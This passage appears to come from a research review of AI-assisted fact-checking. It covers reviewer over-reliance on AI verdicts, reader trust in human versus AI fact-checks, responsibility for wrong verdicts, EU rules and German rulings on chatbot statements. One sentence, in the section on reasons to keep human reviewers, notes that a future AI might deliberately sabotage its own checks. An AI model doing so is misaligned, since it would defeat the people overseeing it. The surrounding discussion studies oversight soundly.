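Xu and colleagues showed people an AI's two most likely answers, with short explanations, for 122 questions where the AI was least confident. The participants' accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the AI's 37.7%. It rose by 17.4 points where the AI was right and by a statistically insignificant 5.3 points where it was wrong. People had mostly adopted good suggestions and had not become reliably better at rejecting bad ones. They also tended to settle on the first suggestion even when the second was correct.

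In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions, which ranged from facts about different cultures to whether an AI was behaving safely or honestly. They chose the tasks because AI models made many mistakes on them. Without help, people scored 62.5%, close to the 65.3% scored by Anthropic's Sonnet model. Someone who always knew which of the two to believe would have scored 78.0%.

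Help from the AI removed much of that potential. On the questions Sonnet got wrong, people who worked alone were right 36.7% of the time, but people who saw three possible answers from Sonnet were right only 20.6% of the time. There was a similar drop, from 36.2% to 21.8%, when a Gemini model helped by splitting the question into smaller ones. Overall accuracy hardly changed, because people did better on the questions the AI got right. A newsroom that looked only at overall accuracy would not notice that its reviewers were catching far fewer of the AI's errors.

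On one set of factual questions, seeing Sonnet's answers lowered people's accuracy by 26.3 points. Sonnet could not search the web when it produced them, so this result applies to badly informed assistants, not to all assistants. The comparison between groups also wasn't a strict experiment, so differences between the participants could account for part of the effect. Across 260 combinations of tasks, confidence measures and pairings, even the best routing rule for each was, on average, 0.3 points worse than using the better member of the pair alone.

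Some teams of people and AI have been more accurate than the AI alone, including at fact-checking. *CANDY* (2025) tested people and language models on Chinese misinformation. On the newer of two groups of claims, the model alone was right 71% of the time, while people who had both the model and web search scored between 76.7% and 86.7%, depending on their education. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), people answered difficult questions in teams with AIs. They got just over a third right alone and 81.7% with the AIs, compared with about three quarters for the best AI on each team. Only 7.7% of final answers differed from both AI answers, so people apparently contributed mainly by picking the right one. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), reviewers of legal documents caught most of the AI's wrong recommendations but accepted some.

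A reviewer can therefore improve on a good AI, but this doesn't happen by default. In the successful cases, people had a useful task, such as searching for evidence or choosing between conflicting answers. Improving on stronger models will probably be harder, because they leave fewer errors to find and the remaining errors may be difficult for people too.

### What happens when the AI is withdrawn?

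A reviewer who depends on the machine may also become worse at checking without it. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, MIT Media Lab, 2025) followed 67 people over four weeks, with sessions in weeks 0, 2 and 4. In each session, participants judged whether four headline-image pairs were real or fake, then discussed the pairs with a chatbot based on GPT-4o, which tried to persuade them if they were wrong. Finally, they judged new pairs alone.

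Talking to the chatbot raised people's accuracy by about 21 percentage points. But when they judged the new pairs without the chatbot immediately afterwards, their accuracy was 15.3 points lower in week 4 than in week 0. Nearly all of this drop came from people mistaking fakes for real items.

The researchers suggest that AI may damage people's ability to detect misinformation in the long term, but their evidence for this is weaker than the headline figure implies. If people had lost the skill, they should also have done worse at the start of each session, before they used the chatbot. Their score at that point was 6.8 points lower in week 4, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the true change could have been anything from a 15.3-point fall to a 1.7-point rise. People may just have been tired, or less alert after half an hour of being told the answers. The study also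 had no group that did the same task without AI, so it can't show whether people would have got worse anyway.

The study is better evidence that people learned nothing lasting from the chatbot. This matches the experiment by Churina and colleagues, in which an assistant made people more accurate immediately but no better ten days later. The study can't measure over-reliance, because the researchers had removed the six items that the AI got wrong during preparation, so agreeing with the chatbot was almost always correct.

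Practice without AI answers may protect reviewers. The raters in the DeepMind experiments improved over time, although many had seen some form of AI help. A newsroom could have its editors research a few claims each week from scratch, without seeing the software's verdict. This would keep them in practice and show how often they disagree with the software.

### When does a reviewer add accuracy?

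When someone reviews an AI's verdicts, the number of correct verdicts changes by:

errors the reviewer fixes − correct verdicts the reviewer spoils

In the invented example, the AI gets 195 of the 300 doubtful claims right and 105 wrong. People who judge the claims without seeing the AI's answers might correct 66 errors and overturn 21 correct verdicts, raising the number of correct verdicts by 45, to 240. People who see the answers first might agree with the AI more often, correcting only 25 errors and overturning 10 correct verdicts, for a gain of 15. They would overturn 11 fewer correct verdicts but leave 41 more errors in place.

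The result is different for the 700 confident claims, where the AI makes only 35 errors. A good reviewer might fix 20 of them, but if that reviewer also wrongly changes just 4% of the 665 correct verdicts, that introduces about 27 new errors and accuracy falls. The more accurate the AI is, the more selective a reviewer has to be about changing its verdicts.

The first condition for a gain in accuracy is therefore that the reviewer makes different mistakes from the machine. Shi and colleagues measured how closely errors coincided, from 0 (no relationship) to 1 (a perfect match), and found 0.60 between Sonnet and Gemini but 0.41 between people and the models. So an unaided person can be a more useful check on an AI than a second AI, even if the person is no more accurate. That advantage shrinks if the reviewer reads the AI's verdict first.

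Having evidence the machine lacks is one of the best ways for a person to make different mistakes from it. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave 192 people questions on law, medicine and an invented language, which most of them knew little about. The participants were right 55% of the time alone and 71% after talking to GPT-3.5, an old model. The model alone was right 75% of the time. An earlier experiment by other researchers had found that people using a chatbot were more accurate than the chatbot alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed its data and concluded that this was probably partly because people answered from their own knowledge where the model had none.

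Models now know far more than most reviewers, so reviewers have to find extra evidence outside their own knowledge. Fact-checkers can get it by asking, as Full Fact's staff did about the uncorrected inflation figure for April 2025. An editor who reads only the documents the software retrieved can check the software's reasoning but can't easily discover that a document is wrong. Searching the open web isn't always enough either. In a second study by Recchia and colleagues, people became more confident in an AI's answers after looking online, even when those answers were wrong.

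Reviewers also need time, though this claim rests more on common sense than on experiments. Someone with 48 seconds per draft can't call a statistician or read a table closely, and accepting the draft is the quickest way to reach the next one. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) considers over-reliance worst in high-volume work, but Shi and colleagues found that spending much more time did not consistently make people more accurate. Extra time probably helps only if reviewers can use it to find new information.

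The remaining condition is that reviewers are free to disagree with the software. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends that reviewers know they may overrule it without harming their careers. This matters most where managers count completed cases, because a reviewer who stops a draft then looks slower than one who approves it. Again, there is little direct evidence from fact-checking. Participants in online experiments lose nothing by disagreeing with the AI, so over-reliance could be worse among employees who risk something by disagreeing.

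### Is accuracy the only reason to have a reviewer?

A human reviewer may be worth having even if accuracy doesn't improve. Vaccaro and colleagues accept this where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation, and consider it reasonable in those cases to ask only whether AI helps the person. Jain and colleagues give reasons for keeping people involved as AI improves. A trick that fools a model may not fool a person, people have long experience of deciding whom to trust with important decisions, and a future AI might deliberately sabotage its own checks.

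Accuracy also gives every mistake equal weight, although editors consider some mistakes worse than others. In the group of 700 confident claims, the reviewer lowered overall accuracy by fixing 20 errors but spoiling 27 correct verdicts. Many editors would still happily accept that result if one of the 20 errors had been a false accusation of fraud and the reviewer had only held back the 27 correct verdicts as uncertain. A person can also hold back a verdict that is technically right but misleading.

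These are good reasons, and they can justify some loss of accuracy or speed, but only if the reviewer sees the right cases and is able to act. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), which concerns AI in public services, points out that human oversight depends partly on which outputs reach the reviewers, as well as on their competence. It recommends recording who justifies an assessment, who can scrutinise it and what triggers action. In the invented example, a false accusation among the 700 confident verdicts would never reach a reviewer. An organisation that wants a person to stop harmful errors would have to select claims for review by the harm they could do as well as by the AI's confidence.

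The organisation would also have to find out whether the reviewer catches errors. One way is to put drafts with known errors into the queue and count how many the reviewer catches. If the reviewer approves most of them, the organisation is getting neither greater accuracy nor much protection, and the reviewer may still take the blame for the next mistake.

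## Do readers respond differently to human and machine fact-checks?

A correct verdict limits misinformation only if readers believe it. It must also not make them so suspicious that they start to doubt true claims. Researchers capture both requirements with a measure called discernment:

discernment = share of true claims believed − share of false claims believed

Suppose readers believe 70% of true headlines and 30% of false ones, so their discernment, the difference between the two, is 40 points. If fact-checks lower both figures by 20 points, readers believe fewer false headlines but also doubt half of the true ones, and their discernment is unchanged. This is a risk because people already err more towards doubt than towards belief, a tendency that *Spotting false news and doubting true news* calls skepticism bias.

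Many experiments measure other outcomes, such as whether people trust the checker or would share the post. Trust in the checker predicts the other outcomes poorly. Glauser describes a study of over 14,000 Americans in which warning labels reduced the sharing of false headlines by roughly 25%. Among people with little trust in fact-checkers, the labels still reduced sharing by more than 16%. People who say they distrust AI fact-checkers may therefore still respond to their warnings.

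### ChatGPT and human fact-checks

The best-known experiment on this question used a model that is now outdated. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024) showed 2,159 Americans 40 political headlines, half of them true. Half of the true headlines and half of the false ones favoured Democrats. Some participants said whether they believed each headline, and others said whether they would share it.

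In both groups, some people saw only the headlines. Others also saw a fact-check by ChatGPT 3.5, a button that revealed this fact-check, or a fact-check written by a person. The researchers generated ChatGPT's fact-checks by telling it that they had seen the claim that day and asking whether it was likely to be true.

ChatGPT correctly identified 90% of the false headlines. But of the 20 true headlines, it called only three true and four false, and was unsure about the other 13. *Beyond AI advice* (2026), which reuses the data, puts its overall accuracy at 52% if "unsure" counts as wrong.

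The machine's fact-checks did not improve discernment. Belief discernment was 4.5 points lower among people who had to see them than among people who saw only headlines, a difference that could be due to chance. It hardly changed when people could choose to see the fact-checks by pressing a button. Human fact-checks raised belief discernment by 18.1 points and sharing discernment by 9.0 points. Most of the gain in belief discernment came from true headlines, which people believed 15.6 points more often.

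The effect of ChatGPT's answers depended on the verdict:

| Headline and ChatGPT's verdict | Number of headlines | Change in belief when people had to see the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| True, called true | 3 | No significant change |
| True, unsure | 13 | No significant change |
| True, called false | 4 | 12.8 points lower |
| False, called false | 18 | No significant change |
| False, unsure | 2 | 9.1 points higher |

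People were 11.1 points more willing to share true headlines that ChatGPT had labelled "true", but also 9.8 points more willing to share false ones it had labelled "unsure". People who chose to see ChatGPT's answers were more likely to believe false headlines, even when the answer was "false". This doesn't show that the answers misled them, because they may have chosen to see answers for headlines they already believed.

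This experiment mostly compared good fact-checks with bad ones, rather than human ones with machine ones. The human fact-checks were always right, opened with a plain statement such as "The above claim is True", and mentioned the publisher's reputation. The researchers didn't tell participants that a person had written them, so the word "human" can't explain the result. They added the human fact-check group in 2024, about a year after the others, because the paper's reviewers asked for it.

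### What changes with a better model?

In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, He, Horne and Nevo (2026) tested a much stronger system, GPT 5.1 with web search. Across two studies, 705 Americans rated how much they trusted eight political headlines before and after questioning a chatbot about each one. The researchers built a left-leaning and a right-leaning chatbot, using different instructions and news sources. Depending on the chatbot and the study, 80% to 91% of verdicts on true headlines and 85% to 91% of verdicts on false ones were correct.

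| Average change in trust, on a five-point scale | Chatbot was right | Chatbot was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| True headlines, first and second study | +0.93 and +1.09 | −0.96 and −1.02 |
| False headlines, first and second study | −0.78 and −0.85 | +0.45 and +0.27 |

A wrong verdict on a true headline lowered trust in it about as much as a correct verdict raised it. On the first study's figures, a chatbot that was right about 90% of true headlines and wrong about the rest would raise average trust in them by 0.9 × 0.93 − 0.1 × 0.96, or about 0.74 points. One that was right half the time would leave average trust almost unchanged. This rough calculation suggests that much of the difference between the 2024 and 2026 results comes from the accuracy of the models.

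The two papers found different effects when chatbots gave uncertain answers. ChatGPT 3.5's uncertain answers made people more likely to believe false headlines, whereas the newer chatbots' "Unverifiable" verdicts lowered trust in such headlines. The wording may explain the difference, because ChatGPT 3.5 often began with "It is possible that", which a reader hoping the headline was true could take as mild support, while "Unverifiable" sounds like a warning. "Unverifiable" verdicts also lowered trust in true headlines by 0.63 points in the first study of the newer chatbots, but raised it slightly in the second.

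The study by He and colleagues had no group with human fact-checks, so it can't show whether human or machine fact-checks work better. The chatbots also had instructions to cite fact-checking organisations such as Snopes where possible, so some of their accuracy came from human fact-checkers.

### The same words under another name

To find out whether the label matters, researchers have to keep the text the same and change only who supposedly wrote it. Two experiments came close to this with chatbots that argued against people's false beliefs. They tested conversations rather than short fact-checks under a post, but they separate the effect of the label from the effect of the text better than most studies do.

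In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) had 955 people discuss a conspiracy theory or another poorly supported belief with GPT-4o. They told some participants they were talking to an AI and others they were talking to an expert. Confidence in conspiracy theories fell by about 10 points out of 100, with no significant difference between the two groups.

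Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, expected a chatbot to reduce belief more when it was labelled as an AI, but found the opposite. Their 554 participants all had negative attitudes to COVID-19 vaccines, and each described a conspiracy theory about the disease. Two groups debated their theories with Claude Sonnet 4. Confidence in the theory fell by about 7 points among people who knew they were talking to an AI, and by about 13 among those who believed they were talking to a student, a journalist or a trainee social worker. People also saw the AI as less neutral than the supposed human.

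Health may account for the conflict, since people may care more about who is advising them when their own health is at stake. Ballot and colleagues also suspect that people have become warier of chatbots. Their sample selection may be another explanation. They removed 87 people who doubted that their partner was human, which may have left the more trusting participants in that group. Boissin and colleagues kept such people in their main analysis, where 21% of those told to expect an expert suspected an AI. Boissin and colleagues also cite a working paper, *Artificial Influence?*, in which AI-written corrections were more persuasive under a human expert's name. In all three experiments, the human label worked as well as the AI label or better, but the size of any advantage is very uncertain.

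### What do people think of AI fact-checkers?

In a nationally representative survey cited in *Prior beliefs & automated fact checking* (Amaddio, Goebel and colleagues, 2026), Americans rated labels from algorithms as less effective than labels from professional fact-checkers. In November 2023, Amaddio, Goebel and colleagues asked 302 people how accurate an AI fact-checker would be. The average guess was 70%, but individual answers ranged from 0% to 100%. Such varied answers probably don't rest on much experience, and people might well answer differently now.

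Experiments on trust suggest that people hold two opposite stereotypes of AI fact-checkers. In *When an AI Says It Is False*, Liao, Lee and colleagues (2026) assigned 291 US adults to human or AI fact-checks that cited evidence against the post, pointed to suspicious wording, or gave no reason. According to Penn State's *Users trust AI and human fact-checkers equally, but for different reasons*, people considered the AI objective and precise but thought it lacked human judgement, and the two views cancelled each other out.

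People understood the evidence-based approach better than the wording-based one, but it was also more likely to remind them that a machine lacks human judgement. An AI that shows its evidence may therefore be clearer without seeming more trustworthy. The study had only about 49 people for each of the six combinations, so it could also have missed small differences in trust.

In *Fact-Checking Misinformation in the Age of AI*, Zhang, Fang and Pan (2026) found that readers responded differently depending on whether a fact-check was credited to a human, an AI or both. The study also varied whether the topic was health or society and whether the correction relied on facts or logic. The 480 participants rated fact-checks credited to an AI lower in quality and had more negative attitudes towards them. Crediting a human and an AI together raised the perceived quality.

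The explanation may be part of why these two studies disagree. In an experiment with the same three kinds of source, Chen, Dai and Mou (2026), in *AI Claims Authority*, found that AI lost credibility when its correction appealed to authority instead of evidence. On the inflation claim, an AI that links to the official table would probably do better than one that says only that economists agree. But Liao and colleagues asked about trust, while Zhang and colleagues asked about quality and attitudes, so the results may conflict less than they seem to.

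Fact-checks that readers rate as low quality can still influence them. In the experiments in *Understanding the Effects of AI-based Credibility Indicators*, an AI's judgement of a news item appeared to affect people more than an expert's did, and it misled them when it was wrong. Volunteers on X tend to rate AI-written notes at least as highly as human-written ones.

### Do progressives and conservatives react differently?

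*AI fact‑checking works, but mostly for progressives*, an article from the University of Colorado's business school, describes two experiments by Guohou Shan, Sunil Wattal and Jason Thatcher. They showed 370 social media users in the United States and Britain true and false posts on subjects such as vaccines, immigration and taxes. Each post had an AI fact-check, a human one or none, and appeared to come from a source with a high or low reputation. AI fact-checks reduced belief in false news more than human ones did, but mainly among progressives. Conservatives responded about equally to both and relied more on the source's reputation.

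A larger experiment suggests the opposite. In *AI fact-checks may be the best way to reduce Republicans' engagement*, Hegemann (2025) showed 1,450 Republicans invented posts endorsing real statements by Donald Trump, most of them false. AI labels reduced engagement with the false posts more than labels from independent fact-checkers, which had no reliable effect. But the effects were small. Across all label types, fact-checking labels lowered engagement with misleading posts by only 1.8 percentage points, from 57.5%.

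Belief and engagement are different outcomes, which may explain some of this. Hegemann counted any reaction, repost or comment as engagement, including a comment like "this is nonsense" under a false post. Someone could also believe a post and scroll past it. The studies also come from different periods. Shan and colleagues used news from 2020 and 2022, when few people had talked to a chatbot, while Hegemann's results appeared in October 2025. Hegemann notes that in a 2020 study, AI labels made Republicans more likely to share false information.

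Readers may also respond differently to different AI fact-checkers, since Republicans and Democrats split over Grok's verdicts but not over Perplexity's. A study by He and colleagues found that even an openly slanted chatbot could change the minds of people on the other side. The slant mattered mainly when the chatbot confirmed a true headline that was politically uncomfortable for the reader, who then gained less trust in it. But when people could choose, 88.8% of liberals picked the left-leaning chatbot and 64.2% of conservatives picked the right-leaning one, so readers who choose their own checker may never see the verdicts that would have corrected them.

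### Does it help to say how accurate the checker is?

Amaddio and colleagues ran two studies with about 1,370 people in all. Everyone read a false claim that a fall in gun ownership had brought violent crime in Kentucky to its lowest level in 50 years, followed by an automated fact-checker's reply that gun ownership had not changed. In the second study, the researchers told some of the 1,072 participants that the checker was 67% accurate and others that it was 97% accurate, though both figures were invented.

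People told that the checker was 97% accurate believed the false claim about half a point less afterwards on a seven-point scale. Their existing political views also mattered less, though they still had an effect. The researchers combined each person's political ideology and attitude to gun control into one score, and measured how much belief in the claim rose with each point towards the liberal side. It rose by 0.43 points when the checker was described as 67% accurate and by 0.28 when it was described as 97% accurate. Two people three points apart on that score would differ in their belief by about 1.3 points with the 67% checker and 0.8 with the 97% one.

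Liberals, who were more likely to favour gun control, also rated the checker as less reliable than conservatives did. Yet in the first study, before anyone had seen a verdict, conservatives expected less of it than liberals did. People seem to judge an unfamiliar checker partly by whether its verdict suits them. If so, the mix of claims in an experiment could determine which party appears to trust AI more. This might explain some of the disagreement between Hegemann's findings and those of the study in two countries.

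In the first study, people who trusted AI more rated the fact-checker as more reliable but were not significantly less likely to believe the false claim after the correction, so trust and belief need to be measured separately. Both studies used a single claim and data from 2023. Neither included a human checker, so they can't show whether one with a stated accuracy of 97% would have persuaded more people.

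### What does "a human reviewed this" change?

Zhang and colleagues come closest to testing a statement about human review. They found that readers think better of a fact-check when it credits a person as well as an AI, but they did not test whether readers then believed more true claims and fewer false ones. Ballot and colleagues did measure belief, but their participants thought they were talking to a person, which implies much more human involvement than reviewing a machine's text. None of these experiments shows that a statement about human review improves discernment or reduces the sharing of falsehoods.

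Telling readers that a person reviewed an AI-generated fact-check might make them trust it more. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) cites research by Altay and Gilardi, who found that people distrust headlines labelled as AI-generated, even true or human-made ones, because they assume that no person was involved. Saying that an editor had approved the verdict would correct that assumption where it is wrong. Ma, Huang and Dennis (2024), in *Unintended Consequences of Disclosing Recommendations by Artificial Intelligence versus Humans*, found that saying an AI had recommended a story reduced belief in true stories but made no material difference to belief in false ones. If mentioning human review offsets this effect, it could help readers accept correct verdicts on true claims.

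But the same label could go on a verdict that an editor researched for an hour and on one that an editor approved in 48 seconds. If the label makes readers more willing to accept any verdict, they will also be more willing to accept wrong ones, and He and colleagues found that wrong verdicts already change minds. A useful test would put the same mixture of right and wrong verdicts under each label and measure belief in true and false claims separately. Meanwhile, an organisation that knows how often its reviewed verdicts are wrong could publish that figure. Readers in the Kentucky experiment took stated accuracy into account, and the figure would give readers some idea of how much the review had achieved, which the word "human" does not.

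## Who is responsible when a verdict is wrong?

Readers can use a published error rate to judge roughly how far to trust a checker, but it does little for someone whose true statement the checker has labelled false. That person will want to know who is responsible, which can mean who caused the error, who could have prevented it, who must correct it or who is legally liable. In a newsroom that works without software, the same few people are usually responsible in all four senses. When software does part of the work, different people can be responsible in each sense, and sometimes one of them is hard to identify.

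### One wrong verdict, four ways to publish it

Suppose a program checks the politician's late-May claim that "inflation reached 9% last month" and takes the March figure, 7%, from the wrong official release. It rates the claim false, although the claim is correct by the Consumer Prices Index. The table shows what happens to this mistake under four arrangements.

| What happens to the verdict | Who could have prevented the error | Who can put it right | Who would probably face a legal claim |
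|---|---|---|---|
| An editor approves it and a newsroom publishes it | The editor, and the managers who set the editor's workload | The newsroom | The newsroom |
| A chatbot gives it to a reader who asked | The company that runs the chatbot | The company, for later readers | The company |
| An AI note writer proposes it as a Community Note and volunteers approve it | The AI's developer, the volunteers as a group, and the platform that designed the entry tests | The volunteers, by changing their ratings, or the AI's owner, by deleting the note | The AI's owner or the platform |
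| A platform's software removes the politician's post | The platform | The platform, by restoring the post | The platform |

In each case, the immediate cause is that a program read the wrong month, and its developers had not made it compare the date of the release with the date of the claim. The chance to notice the error varies much more. The editor only had to open the link and read the heading. Any volunteer could have done that too, but one "not helpful" rating among ten might have changed nothing. Nobody at the chatbot company saw the verdict, and nobody at the platform saw the removal, so their chance came earlier, when they tested the program and decided what to let it do.

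A newsroom has a duty to correct a wrong verdict even if it wasn't careless. If the program had read the right release but the statistics office had got the figure wrong, as it did for April 2025, the editor would have had little chance of catching the error. The newsroom would still owe its readers a correction once it found out.

### Can an error be nobody's fault?

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that some machine errors are nobody's fault. We normally hold people responsible for a machine only if they can control it, which requires knowing roughly what it will do and being able to act on that knowledge. A machine that learns from experience changes in ways its makers can't predict, so neither the maker nor the operator has enough control to deserve the blame, and the machine can't deserve it either. Matthias concluded that society must either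 give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept a gap that the usual ideas about responsibility can't close.

The inflation error fits this description fairly well. No engineer wrote a rule telling the program to use the March release, and perhaps nobody could have foreseen that it would do so for this claim. But the company that runs the program could foresee that some verdicts would be wrong. If tests show that 5% of a program's confident verdicts are false, its owner can expect about 50 errors in every 1,000, without knowing which ones. An owner who chooses to publish all the verdicts anyway is responsible for that choice.

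Deborah Johnson replied more broadly in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (2015), arguing that no technology makes a responsibility gap inevitable, because a gap depends on the practices people adopt for assigning responsibility. This seems right about organisations, which can name someone to answer for a system before they switch it on. But a smaller part of Matthias's argument still holds. An owner who tested the software thoroughly, disclosed the error rate and corrected mistakes quickly might deserve no blame for the politician's case, so someone would answer for the error even though nobody had behaved badly.

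In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish warned that blame can fall on the wrong person. She compared the human operator of an automated system to a car's crumple zone, which collapses in a crash to protect the driver. The operator absorbs the blame and so protects the technology's reputation. One of her cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. The autopilot disconnected after ice blocked the speed sensors, and the pilots, who had little practice in flying by hand at that altitude, lost control. Public accounts concentrated on the pilots' errors, although automation had helped to put them in that position.

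The editor who approves 600 drafts a day could easily be blamed in this way. After the inflation error, a manager could truthfully say that a person had reviewed the verdict and missed the date. The editor does bear some blame, because opening the link was easy. But if Elish is right, anyone investigating the error should also ask how many links an editor could open in 48 seconds, and who set that pace. Community Notes volunteers are less exposed individually, because there are many of them and most use aliases. But a platform could still blame "the community" for approving a note that the platform's own software wrote.

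Rules that require human oversight can make this worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies on governments' use of algorithms and found that they relied on people to do things that, on the available evidence, people do badly, such as judging when an algorithm's advice is wrong. Such policies give false reassurance, because an agency can adopt poor software and point to the official who is supposed to catch its errors. Green wanted to shift the burden to the agency, which would have to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that the planned oversight works, and submit both to public review before using it.

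Green wrote about government decisions, such as those about bail or benefits, where an official often has to judge a prediction about someone's future. An editor can check the inflation verdict more easily, because the official table is easy to look up. So oversight probably has a better chance of working in fact-checking, provided that editors have time for it. Still, reviewers in experiments often accepted wrong answers from an AI, so Green's demand for evidence that oversight works is reasonable for newsrooms too.

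In *Responsible Epistemic Technologies* (2017), Boaz Miller and Isaac Record drew on the theory of knowledge to ask who should answer for the suggestions that a search engine offers as someone types. They argued that people's duties depend on what they can practicably do. Users can't see why a suggestion appeared, but the company can examine its data and change the program, so most of the responsibility belongs to the company. Miller and Record wanted companies to remove suggestions that came from organised attacks, spread damaging stereotypes or linked a particular person to something discreditable.

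On this principle, readers of a chatbot's verdict owe some care, but how much depends on what the chatbot gives them. A reader with a link to the official release could check the month in seconds. Without a link, the reader would have to repeat the research, so the company bears more of the responsibility. Most of Grok's answers on X in early 2026 had no link. Holding companies responsible, however, might lead them to refuse to discuss anyone's statements, including true ones that readers wrongly doubt. Miller and Record listed few things to remove, which limits that risk for search suggestions, but a fact-checking service can hardly avoid discreditable claims about particular people.

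### Who has to tell readers?

The International Fact-Checking Network's code requires member fact-checkers to have a corrections policy that readers can easily find and that explains how they handle major mistakes, especially those that change a verdict. When someone provides credible evidence of one, the member must correct it openly and try to ensure that people who saw the original also see the correction. Members must also tell readers how to complain to the network about breaches of the code.

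The politician in the example could therefore send the newsroom the April release and expect a new verdict, with a visible notice that the old one was wrong. The code makes no exception for errors that began in software. It is voluntary, and the network can't award damages, but a member that ignores it may lose its status. That can cost the member money, since Meta has required its paid fact-checkers to be members.

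There seems to be no comparable code for chatbots. Most chatbots have a button for reporting a bad reply, and a company can fix the answer for the next person who asks, as Google did after NPR's test of its AI, but the reader who already got the wrong inflation verdict hears nothing. In principle, a chatbot company could reach that reader more easily than a newspaper could, because it often knows which accounts received the answer. It could send them a correction, but it would have to admit a great many mistakes. Grok's public replies on X are a little better in this respect, because the politician can find one and answer it.

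Volunteers can correct a mistake in Community Notes, but nobody has a duty to do so. If enough of them change their ratings, the note disappears. People can also ask X for further review of a note on their own post, which sends the question back to volunteers. X's software normally locks a note's status two weeks after the note is written, so evidence that turns up later may come too late to change it. Removing a note is also a poor correction, because someone who read on Monday that the politician was wrong, and finds no note on Friday, cannot tell whether the note was false or merely unpopular.

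### What European law expects of a reviewer

Three European Union laws give some legal weight to whether a person took part in a decision, though at different moments and for different organisations.

| Rule | Whom it binds | Applies since | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 50(4) | Organisations that use AI to write text informing the public on matters of public interest | August 2026 | A label saying that AI produced the text, unless a person reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility |
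| Digital Services Act, Article 17 | Services that host users' content | February 2024 | Reasons for removing or restricting content, including whether software was used |
| Digital Services Act, Article 20(6) | Online platforms, except small firms | February 2024 | Qualified staff to supervise decisions on users' complaints |
| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Article 22 | Organisations that control personal data | May 2018 | Limits on fully automated decisions with serious effects on a person |

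Britain has left the EU, so suppose now that the politician is Irish and the program made the same mistake with Irish figures.

Under the AI Act, the newsroom would not have to label the article as AI-written, because an editor reviewed it and the newsroom holds editorial responsibility for what it publishes. Both conditions are necessary. If the draft had gone out because an editor failed to veto it in time, the newsroom would still have held editorial responsibility, but it would have needed the label because nobody had reviewed the draft. Article 50(4) sets no minimum time or standard for the review, so on its wording 48 seconds could be enough.

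It is less clear how the article applies to the other arrangements. A chatbot's private answer to one reader is probably not "published", although a separate paragraph requires companies to make clear that people are talking to an AI. A public reply from Grok looks much more like published text. For an AI-written Community Note, volunteers' ratings might count as human review, but somebody would also have to accept editorial responsibility. That would be awkward for X, which presents the programme as belonging to its contributors.

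The AI Act's rule concerns labels and leaves liability for a false verdict to other laws. The EU has added a voluntary code of practice on AI-generated content. In *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), the law firm Grünecker reads it as favouring transparency and risk management over treating AI companies as if they had written everything their models produce. Grünecker advises companies that deploy such systems, and the code does not bind courts.

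The Digital Services Act matters most if the platform removed the politician's post. Article 17 allows software to decide alone, but the platform has to tell the politician what it did, which facts and which law or term of service it relied on, whether it used automated means, and how to challenge the decision. The politician then has at least six months to complain free of charge. Under Article 20(6), the platform can't decide that complaint by software alone. The Act therefore guarantees human review only after the post is removed, and only for users who complain. This is a sensible use of scarce staff if most wrongly treated users complain, but otherwise it protects them weakly.

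Both articles concern restrictions, such as removing a post, making it less visible or cutting off payments for it. A note that only marks a post as false probably falls outside them. The politician could then have a legal right to a human decision about a deleted post but not about a false correction that millions of people read.

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts only decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. One mistaken label on an inflation figure would seldom be significant enough, but a permanent ban from a platform where someone earns a living might be. The exceptions include decisions made with the person's consent or necessary for a contract, and in those two cases the person can ask for human intervention and contest the result. Member states must also provide exemptions for journalism, which could exclude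 a newsroom's article from the rule.

European data protection authorities advise that human involvement under Article 22 of the GDPR must be meaningful and come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. In the 2023 SCHUFA case, the EU's highest court ruled that a credit score was itself an automated decision where a lender relied heavily on it, even though the lender made the final choice. By analogy, a fact-checking system might not count as "human-reviewed" under the GDPR if an editor approves everything unread. The same editor might well satisfy the AI Act, so a company can't assume that one review meets both standards.

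### Courts in Germany

Courts have begun to rule on chatbots' statements about people and organisations. The ruling closest to fact-checking concerned a public reply by Grok to a user on X in August 2025. Grok listed German institutions that supposedly depended on state funding and wrote that a large share of the campaign group Campact's money came from the federal government. Campact denied receiving any public money, directly or indirectly.

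The regional court in Hamburg prohibited xAI from repeating the statement, with fines of up to €250,000 for each breach (LG Hamburg, 2025). It rejected the idea that readers discount what an AI writes, because Grok describes its answers as based on facts and users may therefore give them extra weight. xAI had made the statements its own by presenting them on an account it ran. Because the claim was damaging, xAI had to show some support for it but submitted none.

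That silence limits what the case can prove, since the judges never had to deal with a serious defence. The court also issued only an interim order, without a hearing. Hogan Lovells' *Campact v. XAI (Regional Court Hamburg)* lists as unknown whether the order has become final.

Google contested a lawsuit in Munich by two publishers over an AI Overview, one of the summaries it puts above its search results. The overview had linked the publishers to subscription scams run by unrelated companies. On 28 May 2026, the regional court mostly ruled for the publishers (LG München I, 2026). The program had combined information from several websites into a claim that none of them made, so the court treated the claim as Google's own statement. Google therefore couldn't use the Digital Services Act's exemption for companies that only host other people's content. Vetrugno (2026) observes in *Who Speaks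 When the Algorithm Speaks?* that the court applied an unusual theory of liability to an ordinary falsehood.

Google argued that sensible users know they should check the links. The court answered that whoever makes a statement is normally responsible for it even if readers could disprove it with more research, just as a newspaper is responsible for its front page even if the full story is inside. It added that the summaries would be much less useful if everyone had to check every link. The court was willing to consider that Google's duty to check a summary might begin only after a complaint. But Google could have compared the summary with its sources after the publishers complained, and it didn't. When they first wrote, Google told them to use an online form.

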